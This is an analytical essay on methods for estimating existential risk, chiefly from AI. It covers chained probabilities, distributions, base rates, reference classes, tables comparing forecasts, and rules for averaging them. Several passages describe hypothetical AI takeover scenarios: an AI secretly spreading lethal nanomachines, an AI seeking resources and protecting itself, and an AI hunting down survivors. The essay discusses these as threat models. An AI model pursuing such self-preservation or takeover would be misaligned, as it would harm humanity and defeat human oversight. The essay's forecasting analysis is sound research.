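The charge of fallacy is easy to overuse. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* makes it against the pseudonymous blogger, who had split the argument into five stages. The essay points out that even if each stage has a 90 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance that all five do is only 59 per cent. That is the right answer if the stages really are separate and 90 per cent is the right figure for each. The blogger replies that he did condition each stage on the failure of the ones before, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting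 to multiply when an argument needs many things to be true. The objection is stronger against forecasters who refuse to give extreme probabilities. A commenter on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* imagines a chain padded with conditions such as the universe not having collapsed in the meantime. If a forecaster is too modest to go above 99 per cent, ten such conditions reduce her answer by about a tenth, when they should hardly change it.

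A vivid story can also push an estimate up. Soares describes an AI that makes microscopic machines, lets them spread quietly into everyone's bloodstream and then kills everyone at once. The story is easy to imagine, and so quick that the reader may not notice that the AI would need a design that works in the real world, people or equipment to build it, and secrecy until the last moment. Carlsmith notes that developing technology can take laboratories, workers and physical experiments, some of which would be hard to hide. Soares believes that enough intelligence would overcome all this. He may be right, but breaking the story into steps shows that he has to argue for that belief.

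Carlsmith's general reply is that some arguments need more separate things to be true than others. Winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack takes several unlikely events, so estimating its probability as a single step would be a mistake. The skill is in dividing an argument where it naturally divides and making anything that links several steps a separate premise.

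Two tests give some evidence of how large the effect is. Good Judgment told its superforecasters about the fallacy and asked whether their direct estimates of the total risk differed from the products of their step probabilities. Their median total was 1 per cent, while the product of their medians is only 0.2 per cent. That fits Soares's complaint, although a product of medians needn't equal the median of everyone's products, and people who have just filled in six steps may no longer have an independent view of the total. Soares also tested himself, and got about 77 per cent with three steps and 69 per cent with six. The longer form lowered his estimate by 8 points, but Carlsmith got 5 per cent on the same six steps, so they disagree mostly about AI and only a little because of how they set out the sum.

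### Distributions in place of single figures

Carlsmith's 40 per cent for the third premise could come from someone who is confident that the answer is close to 40, or from someone who thinks that safe AI will be either quite easy or very hard and doesn't know which. Analysts can record the difference by giving each step a range of possible values, with a weight on each, and then working out the resulting range for the overall probability. When there are many steps, they use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each step, multiplies the values together, and repeats this thousands of times.

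Suppose an estimate has two steps, each with a probability of either 10 or 90 per cent, and the forecaster thinks the two values equally likely. Her average for each step is 50 per cent, so multiplying the averages gives 25 per cent. Multiplying each possible pair of values instead gives a quarter chance that the total is 1 per cent, a half chance that it is 9, and a quarter chance that it is 81. The mean is still 25 per cent, but the median is 9, and there is a three-in-four chance that the risk is 9 per cent or less.

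*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Froolow, 2022) applied this approach to Carlsmith's model. The title refers to earlier work on why we see no alien civilisations, which replaced single figures with distributions in a similar chain of factors. Froolow concluded that, because the steps are uncertain, we probably live in a fairly safe world, with most of the danger concentrated in a minority of possible worlds.

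This is a useful way to picture the problem, but it doesn't show that the risk is lower than people thought. Someone who has to decide now without knowing which world she is in should use the mean, and in the example the mean is 25 per cent with or without the distributions. Quoting the median, or another figure that gives less weight to the worst worlds, makes the danger look smaller without any new evidence about AI.

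The usual simulation also draws each step independently. If the two steps in the example were always both high or both low, the total would be equally likely to be 1 or 81 per cent, and the mean would rise to 41 per cent. Carlsmith tried sampling from ranges himself, which narrowed the spread of his totals, but he warned that it missed some of the correlations between steps. A simulation of this kind can therefore repeat the error that worries Soares.

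Ranges that come from asking many people show how much those people disagree. A random draw from them may combine one person's short timeline with another's confidence that solutions will be easy, a view that nobody holds. Distributions are most helpful for deciding what to study. In the example, finding out whether a step is at 10 or 90 per cent would greatly change the answer, so research that could settle it may be more useful than a slightly better average.

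### Risk models for nearer harms

Engineers have multiplied chains of probabilities for decades. Jackson and colleagues trace the practice to a study of nuclear reactor safety that the US regulator published in 1975, which combined fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts with a disaster, such as damage to the reactor core, and works back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches each time a safety system works or doesn't. Carlsmith's argument is like a single path through an event tree, and the routes that Soares says are missing are like the other branches.

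Several groups have recently tried to build fuller models for AI. The most detailed, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. It first estimates these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI. Experts then estimate how the quantities would change if an AI system reached a given score on a test of its abilities. They give a most likely value and a range for each quantity, using a version of the Delphi method, and a Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates.

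With invented numbers, suppose 20 criminal groups each attack hospitals five times a year, 2 per cent of the attacks succeed, and each success does $10 million of damage. That makes two successes and $20 million of damage a year. If a new AI system attracts ten more groups and doubles the success rate, successes rise to six a year and damage to $60 million. A regulator could compare the extra $40 million with a limit set in advance. Aviation already uses limits of this kind. Murray and colleagues cite an American rule that failures which would stop an aircraft from flying and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

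The model can also be wrong in a way people would notice. If it predicts ten times the usual losses and the next year's figures show no change, the modellers know it needs fixing.

These models are still a long way from estimating extinction. Murray and colleagues hope their method will work for loss of control, but they have tested it mainly on cyberattacks. They don't claim it suits diffuse harms that build up through many knock-on effects, and they say data on actual harm from AI is scarce. Touzet and colleagues found that other published scenarios tend to focus on one kind of risk, rarely follow it to the final harm, and usually lack estimates of how one step affects the next.

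Engineers can model linked steps with a Bayesian network, which gives each event a probability for every combination of the events that influence it. The chance of finding a taxi, for example, can depend on whether it is snowing. But the number of combinations grows fast with the number of influences, and each combination needs a probability. Experts find it hard to supply good ones even for cyberattacks.

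More effort won't remove some of the other obstacles. Jackson and colleagues explain that the classical methods assume engineers can list in advance the ways a machine might fail. A reactor has known parts and a limited job, whereas a general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings and can make errors that are hard to spot. They find that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, with increasingly detailed scenarios but few ways to assign them probabilities.

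The later steps are the hardest to estimate. Data on fraud and hacking can improve an estimate of how much damage an AI-assisted attack does, but they are of very little help in judging whether a trillion-dollar disaster would end in permanent disempowerment, the step on which Carlsmith and the superforecasters differ most. There is no earlier case to set a baseline and no annual loss figure to check the answer against. Murray and colleagues do mention one subject on which the lack of disasters is informative, because the absence of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on how common they can be.

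## Using base rates and comparing AI with other risks

A long run without disasters can also limit estimates of extinction risk. *Homo sapiens* has lived with asteroids, volcanoes and plagues for at least 200,000 years, so the chance that nature wipes us out in any one year can't be very high. The past frequency of an event is called its base rate, and forecasters often start from it and adjust for whatever has changed. This works fairly well for natural disasters. For pandemics and nuclear war, the record contains only smaller cases, so analysts have to extrapolate a long way. For AI there is no record, so forecasters have to use a base rate from something else.

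### How dangerous nature can be

If the risk of extinction is the same every year, a species' chance of surviving for *t* years is e^(−*μt*), where *μ* is the annual risk. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) looked for values of *μ* that would make humanity's survival so far very unlikely. At an annual risk of 1 in 87,000, *μt* over humanity's 200,000 years is 2.3, so the chance of surviving this long would have been e^(−2.3), or 10 per cent. At 1 in 14,000, it would have been about one in a million. Using longer survival records reduces the upper limit on *μ*.

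| Start of the record | Length | Annual risk that gives a 10% chance of surviving so long | Annual risk that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These are upper limits, so the true risk could be far lower. A risk of 1 in 870,000 a year is about 0.01 per cent a century, which is also Ord's estimate for natural disasters.

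The calculation has a weakness because only members of a species that has survived can do it. If a species needed 200,000 years to develop science, anyone able to do the calculation would find 200,000 years of survival behind them, however dangerous the world had been.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that this matters much less if the arrival of science depends partly on luck. In a world with an extinction risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, where science typically takes a million years to appear, almost every species would die out before developing science. The few that succeeded would do so exceptionally early, after about 1,000 years. Their scientists would find a very short record, whereas ours is 200 times as long. In the paper's simplest model, correcting for this effect raises the strict limit by at most a fifth and the looser one by less than a factor of two.

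The objection holds only if science takes a nearly fixed time to appear, with almost no chance of an early start. That seems unlikely, because people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before the same change spread through Europe and western Asia.

Other records are also consistent with these limits. Fossils suggest that a typical mammal species has an annual extinction risk of 1 in 560,000 or less, and *Homo erectus* lasted for 1.7 million years. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres wide hit Earth about once every 6 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions may be more common, at about one every 17,000 years, but people survived an enormous one at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago.

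These limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of possible causes, reports the risk researcher Seth Baum's objection that modern civilisation is fragile in ways that early humans were not. For example, a government could mistake a small asteroid for a nuclear attack, or airliners could spread a disease that would once have died out in one valley. The limits are still useful in such cases, because anyone who claims that a natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of killing everyone has to explain what made it at least 14 times more dangerous than all natural dangers combined used to be.

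### Extending the record of pandemics and wars

Teams in the 2022 forecasting tournament (XPT) looked up how often a pandemic had killed more than 1 per cent of humanity within five years. According to Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, most teams settled on an annual rate of 0.3 to 0.35 per cent, or about one such pandemic every three centuries. If that rate still held, the chance of another by 2100 would be 20 to 24 per cent. COVID-19 would not have counted, because it killed perhaps 25 million people, or 0.3 per cent of humanity.

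The superforecasters' median for a natural pandemic of that size was only 3.6 per cent, and specialists in biological risk gave 8.1 per cent. Both groups thought vaccines, antibiotics and disease monitoring had made the past a poor guide. One team added that many of the worst epidemics struck people with no immunity to a disease already common elsewhere, as smallpox did in the Americas. The world is now so connected that a comparable disaster would need a new disease. However, fast travel spreads infections sooner, and there are more old people, who are more likely to die from them.

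Analysts have to extrapolate much further to estimate the chance of extinction. A pandemic that killed 1 per cent of humanity would kill 80 million people, and extinction would kill a hundred times as many. One method is to fit a curve to past events and extend it. The curve is often a power law, in which each tenfold rise in deaths makes an event rarer by a fixed factor. The table starts with a 0.3 per cent annual chance of 80 million deaths and shows how much the extinction estimate depends on that factor.

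| How much rarer a tenfold deadlier pandemic is | Annual chance of 8 billion deaths | Chance over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 times | 0.03% | 2.2% |
| 10 times | 0.003% | 0.2% |
| 32 times | 0.0003% | 0.02% |

It is hard to tell which row is right from only a handful of great pandemics. The curve also leaves out the things that would make the last people harder to kill than the first, such as remote islands, quarantine and natural immunity. If you extend it one step further, it gives a probability for a pandemic that kills 80 billion people, which is more people than exist. The superforecasters' estimates don't fall by a constant factor. They put the chance that a natural pandemic kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 1 per cent, about a quarter of their figure for 1 per cent of humanity. They put the chance of extinction at 0.0018 per cent, more than 500 times lower than their figure for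 a tenth of humanity.

Engineered pandemics have almost no historical record. Most teams counted only attacks that had killed enough people to meet the question's threshold, which usually gave a base rate of zero. Japan's use of biological weapons against China in the Second World War was one of the few exceptions. Most teams also expected technology to make dangerous pathogens easier to create, so the base rate could understate the future risk.

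For nuclear war, forecasters can count close calls, but they have to guess how close each one was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues quote President Kennedy's guess that the odds of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were between one in three and even. On the assumption that one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone, his guess implies that the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the strict limit on natural risk.

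That second number depends heavily on nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and ruins harvests. One group of modellers estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, while another expects much less soot and a milder effect. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* cites this uncertainty as a major reason participants disagreed about the risk of extinction.

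Even the worse of those models leaves around 3 billion people alive, which is the main argument for a very low estimate. The superforecasters' medians were a 4 per cent chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.074 per cent chance of extinction, which imply that about one such catastrophe in 54 would kill everyone. If the true figure is one in 10,000, the same 4 per cent chance of catastrophe gives a 0.0004 per cent chance of extinction. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* had read the forecasters' arguments and thought they had considered the right things but still reached much too high a figure. Ord takes a similar view of the science and knows of no established way for a war with today's arsenals to cause extinction. The main difficulty is deciding how much probability to give to a mechanism that nobody has thought of.

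### Borrowing a record for AI

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff collected what forecasters call reference classes, here sets of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble, and worked out how often each kind of event had ended in disaster.

The most familiar comparison is with the arrival of humans. About half of all megafauna species, including mammoths, died out soon after people reached them. Bostrom makes a similar point with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on us than on them. The comparison has some logic, because if intelligence leads an AI to seek resources and protect itself, it should have led intelligent animals to do the same, and in humans it did. But people drove other species extinct largely by hunting them and spreading disease, which may have little to do with how an AI would behave. The comparison is also weaker because we will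 have some say in the design of AI, and other species had none in ours.

It is also unclear which other species belong in the reference class, and the rate depends heavily on which are included. There are eight species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven have never driven another species to extinction. If they also count as intelligent newcomers, the rate drops from 50 per cent to about 6 per cent. If all 450 or so primate species count, it drops to 0.1 per cent.

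A much more reassuring reference class consists of other things that people have said could end humanity, including asteroids, exploding stars and biological attacks. Their chances of causing extinction within fifty years average about 0.005 per cent, and the highest is 0.056 per cent. (He estimated the chance for biological attacks with a power law like the one above.) The argument for using this class is that AI is also an alleged threat and the class reflects how hard it is to kill everyone. But unlike an asteroid, a capable AI could respond to people's attempts to stop it.

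A third class contains past inventions that looked dangerous at the time. None has caused extinction, but it would be far too confident to put the rate at exactly zero, so he used a standard statistical correction. If humanity has survived all *n* threatening inventions so far, the estimated risk from the next one is 0.5/(*n* + 1). This gives about 6 per cent with seven inventions and 0.6 per cent with eighty, which is close to the range he reports. AI clearly belongs in this class, but the estimate depends on a judgement about how many inventions looked threatening, and the 0.5 is an assumption that no data can replace. The problem with observers also applies here, because nobody could compile the list if one of the inventions had killed everyone.

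Across all his classes, the chance that AI causes extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The average is 0.03 per cent using the geometric mean, which gives less weight to the highest figures, or 4 per cent using the ordinary mean. He also estimated that AI might come to control between 5 and 60 per cent of the resources now available to people, depending on the comparison he used, such as the share of assets held by governments and companies. He thinks the existential risk, which includes permanent disempowerment, should lie between the two sets of figures, since control by AI need not be bad for people.

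Critics call this kind of argument reference-class tennis, because one side cites mammoths, the other cites asteroids, and the disagreement remains. Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are more plausible than others, and that it helps to see which ones a given answer relies on. That seems right. Most of these classes don't support near-certainty of doom, and someone who dismisses the danger has to rely heavily on asteroids and explain why the mammoths don't matter. But he chose how much weight to give each class by intuition, so the method still depends on judgement.

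### AI beside the other risks

The table below compares Ord's estimates from *The Precipice* with the tournament's medians, which Hadshar, Williams and others published for the Forecasting Research Institute. Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over about a hundred years. The tournament asked about extinction by 2100, and about catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. "Specialists" are AI researchers in the AI row, nuclear experts in the nuclear row and so on.

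| Risk | Ord: existential catastrophe | Superforecasters: extinction | Specialists: extinction | Superforecasters: a tenth die | Specialists: a tenth die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% (1 in 10) | 0.38% | 3% | 2.13% | 12% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% (1 in 30) | 0.01% | 1% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 0.074% | 0.55% | 4% | 8% |
| Climate change | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | no comparable figure | no comparable figure | no comparable figure | no comparable figure |
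| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.85% |
| Other natural disasters | 0.01% | 0.0043% | no figure | 0.05% | no figure |
| All causes | 17% (1 in 6) | 1% | 6% | 9% | 20% |

AI ranks first in four of the five columns. The exception is the superforecasters' column for catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, where they rated nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to be the cause. This affected how they divided a hypothetical $50 billion between the risks in the survey after the tournament, assuming nobody yet spent anything on them. They gave the largest share to nuclear war and the second largest to AI, but put AI first when dividing an extra $10,000.

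The order of the risks below AI changes from column to column. Ord thinks engineered pandemics are 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters think nuclear war is 7 times as likely as engineered pandemics to cause extinction. The tournament's biological specialists gave engineered pandemics a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, nearly twice the nuclear specialists' figure for nuclear war, although Williams writes that every group considered biology the least likely of the three man-made dangers to cause extinction. Only seven biological specialists answered the question, so one or two different answers could have reversed the order.

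AI ranks first for extinction risk largely because the superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was more likely than others to leave no survivors. Their extinction figures divided by their catastrophe figures imply that about one AI catastrophe in 6 would kill everyone, compared with one in 54 for nuclear war, one in 80 for engineered pandemics and one in 560 for natural ones. Wars end and epidemics run out of people to infect, but a hostile AI could keep looking for survivors, though several teams doubted that it would. This difference is a good reason for a ranking by extinction risk to differ from a ranking by deaths.

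Other gaps have more to do with methods. Ord's column includes permanent disempowerment and the tournament's columns don't, which matters a great deal for AI. His figures for nuclear war and natural disasters are still within about a factor of two of the superforecasters' figures for extinction, but his figure for AI is 26 times theirs, and his figure for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times theirs. The estimates differ most for risks that depend on what people will learn to build and how they choose to use it, because physics and the historical record restrict those estimates less. The Institute also found that participants who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others. A general inclination to see danger can therefore explain why one person's whole column is higher than another's, but not why AI comes first within a column.

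The specialists' figures are hard to compare across risks because each row comes from different people, who may have chosen their field because they already thought the danger serious. The gap between specialists and superforecasters is largest for AI in percentage points, but not in proportion. The AI specialists' figure for extinction is 8 times the superforecasters', about the same as the ratio for nuclear war, while the biological specialists' figure is 100 times the superforecasters'.

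Not everyone who has estimated AI risk ranks it near the top. Hadshar lists an estimate by Fodor of 0.0005 per cent, or 1 in 200,000, for extinction by 2120. That is 20,000 times lower than Ord's figure for existential catastrophe from AI, and more than 100 times lower than the superforecasters' figure for extinction from nuclear war. Freitas-Groff's lowest figure for AI, 0.01 per cent by 2070, would also put AI well below nuclear war. Some critics think the estimates for other risks are too high. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite Thorstad, who argues that Ord overestimated the danger from climate change and engineered pandemics. If he is right, AI's lead over those risks in Ord's estimates should be larger.

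The climate row shows that people treat gaps in the evidence differently. Ord considers direct extinction from warming very unlikely. The climate researcher Luke Kemp and his colleagues say that scientists have hardly explored the worst cases. In one of these, low-lying clouds would disappear at very high levels of carbon dioxide, adding a further 8 degrees of warming. A forecaster can assign some probability to a neglected possibility, or wait to do so until someone shows that it could happen. Forecasters who take the first approach will give higher estimates for almost every man-made risk, and most of all for AI.

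The people in the table mostly agree that AI is the most likely cause of extinction, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because estimates of AI risk, high or low, can't be checked against a historical record. A nuclear expert who predicted a nuclear war every decade, by contrast, would have to explain the eighty years without one. The gap between AI and the other risks is therefore much less certain than the percentages in the table make it seem.

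### What has changed since Ord's estimates

Ord revisited four of his risks in a talk in February 2024. He said that the danger from climate change had fallen and the danger from nuclear war had risen, while pandemics and AI had seen many changes but no clear overall direction. He declined to give new numbers because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and thought none of the risks had moved that far. His published figures therefore still put climate change and nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 each, although he presumably now considers nuclear war the greater risk.

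On climate, he noted that the range of estimates for the effect of carbon dioxide had narrowed, and that emissions were heading for a level between the two lowest of the UN panel's four original scenarios. Many of the most alarming predictions had assumed the highest scenario.

He named three developments affecting the risk of nuclear war. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to fighting one another. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire two years after his talk, with no option to renew it. He expected stockpiles to grow again, which would weaken one of his reasons for a low estimate. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45 per cent of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had pulled out of the field.

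The news about pandemics was more mixed. Companies produced several COVID-19 vaccines within a year, when the previous record for any vaccine was ten years. Better air filtration and germ-killing ultraviolet light could protect people even from unidentified pathogens. But the British and US governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, and some scientists continued to make pathogens more dangerous to study them.

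When Ord wrote his book, the leading AI systems were agents that learned to win games and had no information about human values. Language models are trained on more writing about ethics than most philosophers have read, so the problem is now to make them act on it. Ord also found it reassuring that language models were not agents by nature, because his original scenario then didn't directly apply. This is less reassuring now that companies are turning them into agents. The race between the largest technology companies worried him, but he was encouraged that governments had begun to take the danger seriously.

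RAND reached a similar overall view in an assessment of six threats: AI, asteroids and comets, sudden climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. It found that the total risk of a global catastrophe had been increasing and would probably continue to over the next decade, while the danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes would stay the same.

### Why the rows can't simply be added

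The superforecasters' medians for the separate causes of extinction add up to less than 0.5 per cent, but their median for extinction from any cause was 1 per cent. Medians for separate causes needn't add up to the median for the total, and some forecasters may have been thinking of dangers that aren't in the table. Adding the estimates would be wrong even for a single careful forecaster, because the risks affect one another.

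AI can make several other risks worse. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists briefing for policymakers, says that AI could help spread chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and make large cyberattacks easier. RAND has compiled an index of AI tools that could help someone make a biological weapon. Very few people want to release a deadly pathogen, but Ord is concerned that as more people become able to, it becomes more likely that one of them will.

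AI can also reduce the other risks. When Ord wrote his book, biologists had worked out the shapes of about 50,000 proteins. DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted the shapes of 200 million, which could help people design drugs and vaccines. Suppose a forecaster expects superhuman AI by 2040 and thinks it will either take over or end infectious disease. Those beliefs should lead her to give a low probability to a great pandemic in the 2080s, even if she thinks biology is extremely dangerous today.

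In 2025 a team at RAND examined whether an AI could cause human extinction using nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate, setting aside whether it would want to. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, wrote in Scientific American that the team began as sceptics and concluded that causing extinction would be very hard for an AI, but not impossible. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that they found nuclear war and climate change unlikely to cause extinction, and pandemics a bigger threat.

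Even with a pathogen, causing human extinction would be difficult. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave 800,000 people, 160 times the tournament's threshold for extinction, and something would then have to find the survivors. The study is useful evidence against the assumption that a sufficiently clever system could easily cause human extinction. However, it doesn't give a probability, its conclusion about extinction has little bearing on disempowerment, and it can't rule out a weapon that nobody has invented yet.

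If pathogens are the most promising of these routes for a hostile AI, better defences against pandemics would reduce the risk in both the AI and pandemic rows of the table. Forecasters may also count some deaths from a pandemic caused by AI in both rows, depending on how each forecaster attributes them.

One disaster can also leave the world less able to cope with the next. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins suggest that a planet recovering from a nuclear war might be unable to organise a mission to deflect an asteroid. They note that the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs struck a world already under stress from huge volcanic eruptions. Events that could never cause extinction alone may therefore deserve more attention than they would get if each risk were ranked separately.

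Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war this century, and that one such war in a hundred would kill everyone. A table of existential risks would then list nuclear war at 0.1 per cent. Suppose also that the risk from AI is 10 per cent without a nuclear war but 20 per cent after one, because the surviving governments no longer trust one another enough to agree on safety rules. The table would list AI at 11 per cent, the average of the two weighted by the chance of war. Preventing nuclear war would remove 0.1 percentage points from the nuclear row and 1 point from the AI row, so it would reduce existential risk eleven times as much as the nuclear row suggests.

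## Combining conflicting estimates and judging their reliability

Estimates of AI risk range from a small fraction of 1 per cent to 50 per cent or more. The usual way to combine them into one figure is to take an average, but different kinds of average give very different results when the estimates are this far apart.

### Three averages of the same five estimates

If five people put the risk at 0.1, 1, 5, 10 and 50 per cent, the arithmetic mean is 13.2 per cent and the median is 5 per cent.

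The third common rule is to take the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 10 per cent means one chance of catastrophe to nine of safety, so the odds are 1 to 9. The five estimates become odds of 1 to 999, 1 to 99, 1 to 19, 1 to 9 and 1 to 1. Multiplying the second numbers together gives 16,912,071. Because there are five estimates, we then take the fifth root, which is 27.9. The pooled odds are therefore 1 to 27.9, or one chance in 28.9, which is about 3.5 per cent.

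The three rules also respond differently when someone changes their mind or more people join in.

| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original five | 13.2% | 5% | 3.5% |
| The lowest falls from 0.1% to 0.001% | 13.2% | 5% | 1.4% |
| The highest rises from 50% to 90% | 21.2% | 5% | 5.3% |
| Five more people repeat the 5% estimate | 9.1% | 5% | 4.2% |

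The arithmetic mean makes sense if the funder thinks that one of the forecasters is right and can't tell which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who put an event at 1 and 10 per cent. If each is equally likely to be right, the chance of the event is 5.5 per cent. The geometric mean of odds would give 3.2 per cent. (Averaging log odds is another name for the same rule.)

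People who prefer the geometric mean of odds usually assume that every forecaster has some evidence the others lack. Someone who answers 0.001 per cent instead of 0.1 may have a very good reason, but the difference hardly changes the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean also gives the same result whether forecasters pool their estimates before or after updating on evidence they all interpret the same way. Suppose two people put the risk at 1 and 50 per cent, and then both see a test result that is three times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe. Each should triple their odds. With the geometric mean, they reach 23 per cent either way. With the arithmetic mean, they get 51 per cent if they pool before updating and 39 per cent if they pool afterwards.

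There is a good reply to this objection to the arithmetic mean. If only one of the two is right, the test result is also evidence about which one, and it favours the pessimist. The funder should therefore give the pessimist more weight, and with the adjusted weights she gets 51 per cent either way.

Tests on ordinary questions favour the geometric rule. When Satopää and colleagues pooled the answers of 1,300 forecasters to 69 geopolitical questions, the rule beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. It narrowly beat them again on about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Giving more weight to recent forecasts mattered more than the choice of rule. With that weighting, even the arithmetic mean had a Brier score of 0.122, better than the geometric rule's 0.130 without it.

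Some forecasters also push the pooled figure away from 50 per cent by raising the pooled odds to a power, which they call extremising. They do this because separate pieces of evidence that point the same way are stronger together than any one of them alone. One calculation recommends a power of 1.73, which would cut the estimate in the example from 3.5 to 0.3 per cent. Extremising gave the best results in the geopolitical test but no clear improvement on Metaculus, and it is hard to justify if the forecasters have all read the same things.

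The median limits the effect of careless extreme answers, but it also limits the effect of well-informed extreme answers. The choice of rule for combining estimates has affected published figures. For example, the headline estimate of 1.6 per cent in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* is a geometric mean of odds.

The case for using the arithmetic mean is stronger for AI than those tests suggest. The participants in the 2022 tournament spent four months sharing their reasons and still disagreed, so their disagreement probably came less from private evidence than from different overall views of the future, at most one of which can be right. But the highest answer contributes 10 of the 13.2 points in the example, so the arithmetic mean depends heavily on how many pessimists the organiser happened to ask. Reporting all three averages is safest.

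### Counting copied opinions once

In the last row of the table, five extra people repeat the 5 per cent estimate, which doubles the length of the list and moves both means towards 5. The means move this way even if the five people read the figure somewhere, in which case they have added no evidence. They add evidence only if they worked it out for themselves.

Shared errors have a similar effect even when forecasters don't copy each other. Statisticians measure the overlap by a correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 if people's errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If every pair of forecasters has the same correlation, *n* forecasters are worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are worth 1.8 and a hundred are worth just under 2. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood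 of Existential Hazards*, warn that when people share a bias, a larger group can do worse than a smaller one. They doubt that anonymous questionnaires would solve the problem in a field where everyone knows everyone else.

Estimates of existential risk may not be independent of one another. Aird (2020), then at Convergence Analysis, collected every estimate he could find into a public spreadsheet, and warned that many of the people in it had probably seen one another's numbers or talked at length. The AI section of the May 2020 version has nine rows, with estimates from 0.05 to 50 per cent. Five are exactly 5 or 10 per cent. At least four come from the Future of Humanity Institute or people who worked there, and one of those people, Stuart Armstrong, appears in two rows. The AI researcher Rohin Shah gave about 5 per cent, and described this as his opinion before he took account of other people's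 views. Most of the others didn't say whether their estimates took account of other people's views.

A few famous estimates have been very influential. In *Database of existential risk estimates*, the post that introduced the spreadsheet, Aird guesses that most of his readers had already seen the results of the 2008 Oxford conference survey. He had found the results in three 80,000 Hours articles and believes they contributed to his own career change. The original report doesn't give the number of participants, but Beard and colleagues say there were thirteen.

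Aird expected Ord's table to play the same role for another dozen years. If later estimates resemble Ord's, he may have been about right, or the later forecasters may have started from his figures. Ord's own account of his precision may encourage people to rely on those figures. He wrote that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, and Aird replies in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* that this sounds remarkably certain for such a subject. According to a commenter, the factor of three probably comes from rounding to the nearest power of ten, which alone can put an estimate off by a factor of up to √10, or about 3.2.

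Aird's remedy was to have readers fill in a blank spreadsheet before seeing the collected answers, hoping that many different numbers would sway them in different directions. This helps a little. But AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* draws heavily on Aird's collected answers, so a reader who consults both may mistake what is mostly one source for two.

### Whether the numbers are too weak for policy

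Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that no method of combining these estimates can make them reliable. They say a forecaster can persuade a sceptic to accept an estimate in only three ways: by pointing to how often similar things have happened, by deriving the estimate from a trusted theory, or by asking people to rely on her forecasting record. They think all three fail for AI.

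They accept that no event has a perfect reference class, and that what matters is how well the available ones fit. Car insurers who use different sets of past drivers might get estimates that differ by 20 per cent, which is accurate enough for their business. But we can't infer from extinct animals or past industrial revolutions whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Freitas-Groff did find reference classes for AI, but his highest figure was more than 1,600 times his lowest, which supports their point. Counting actual deaths from AI doesn't help either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal expects that a trend fitted to those deaths would imply a tiny risk of extinction, but that trend would describe today's systems, not the ones people fear.

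They compare the theory behind estimates of AI risk with the theory behind estimates of asteroid risk. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and physicists can use data from nuclear tests to work out how much dust would ruin world agriculture. The closest equivalent for AI is an estimate of how much computing power would match a human brain. That estimate rests on much weaker assumptions and can't show whether people could control the result.

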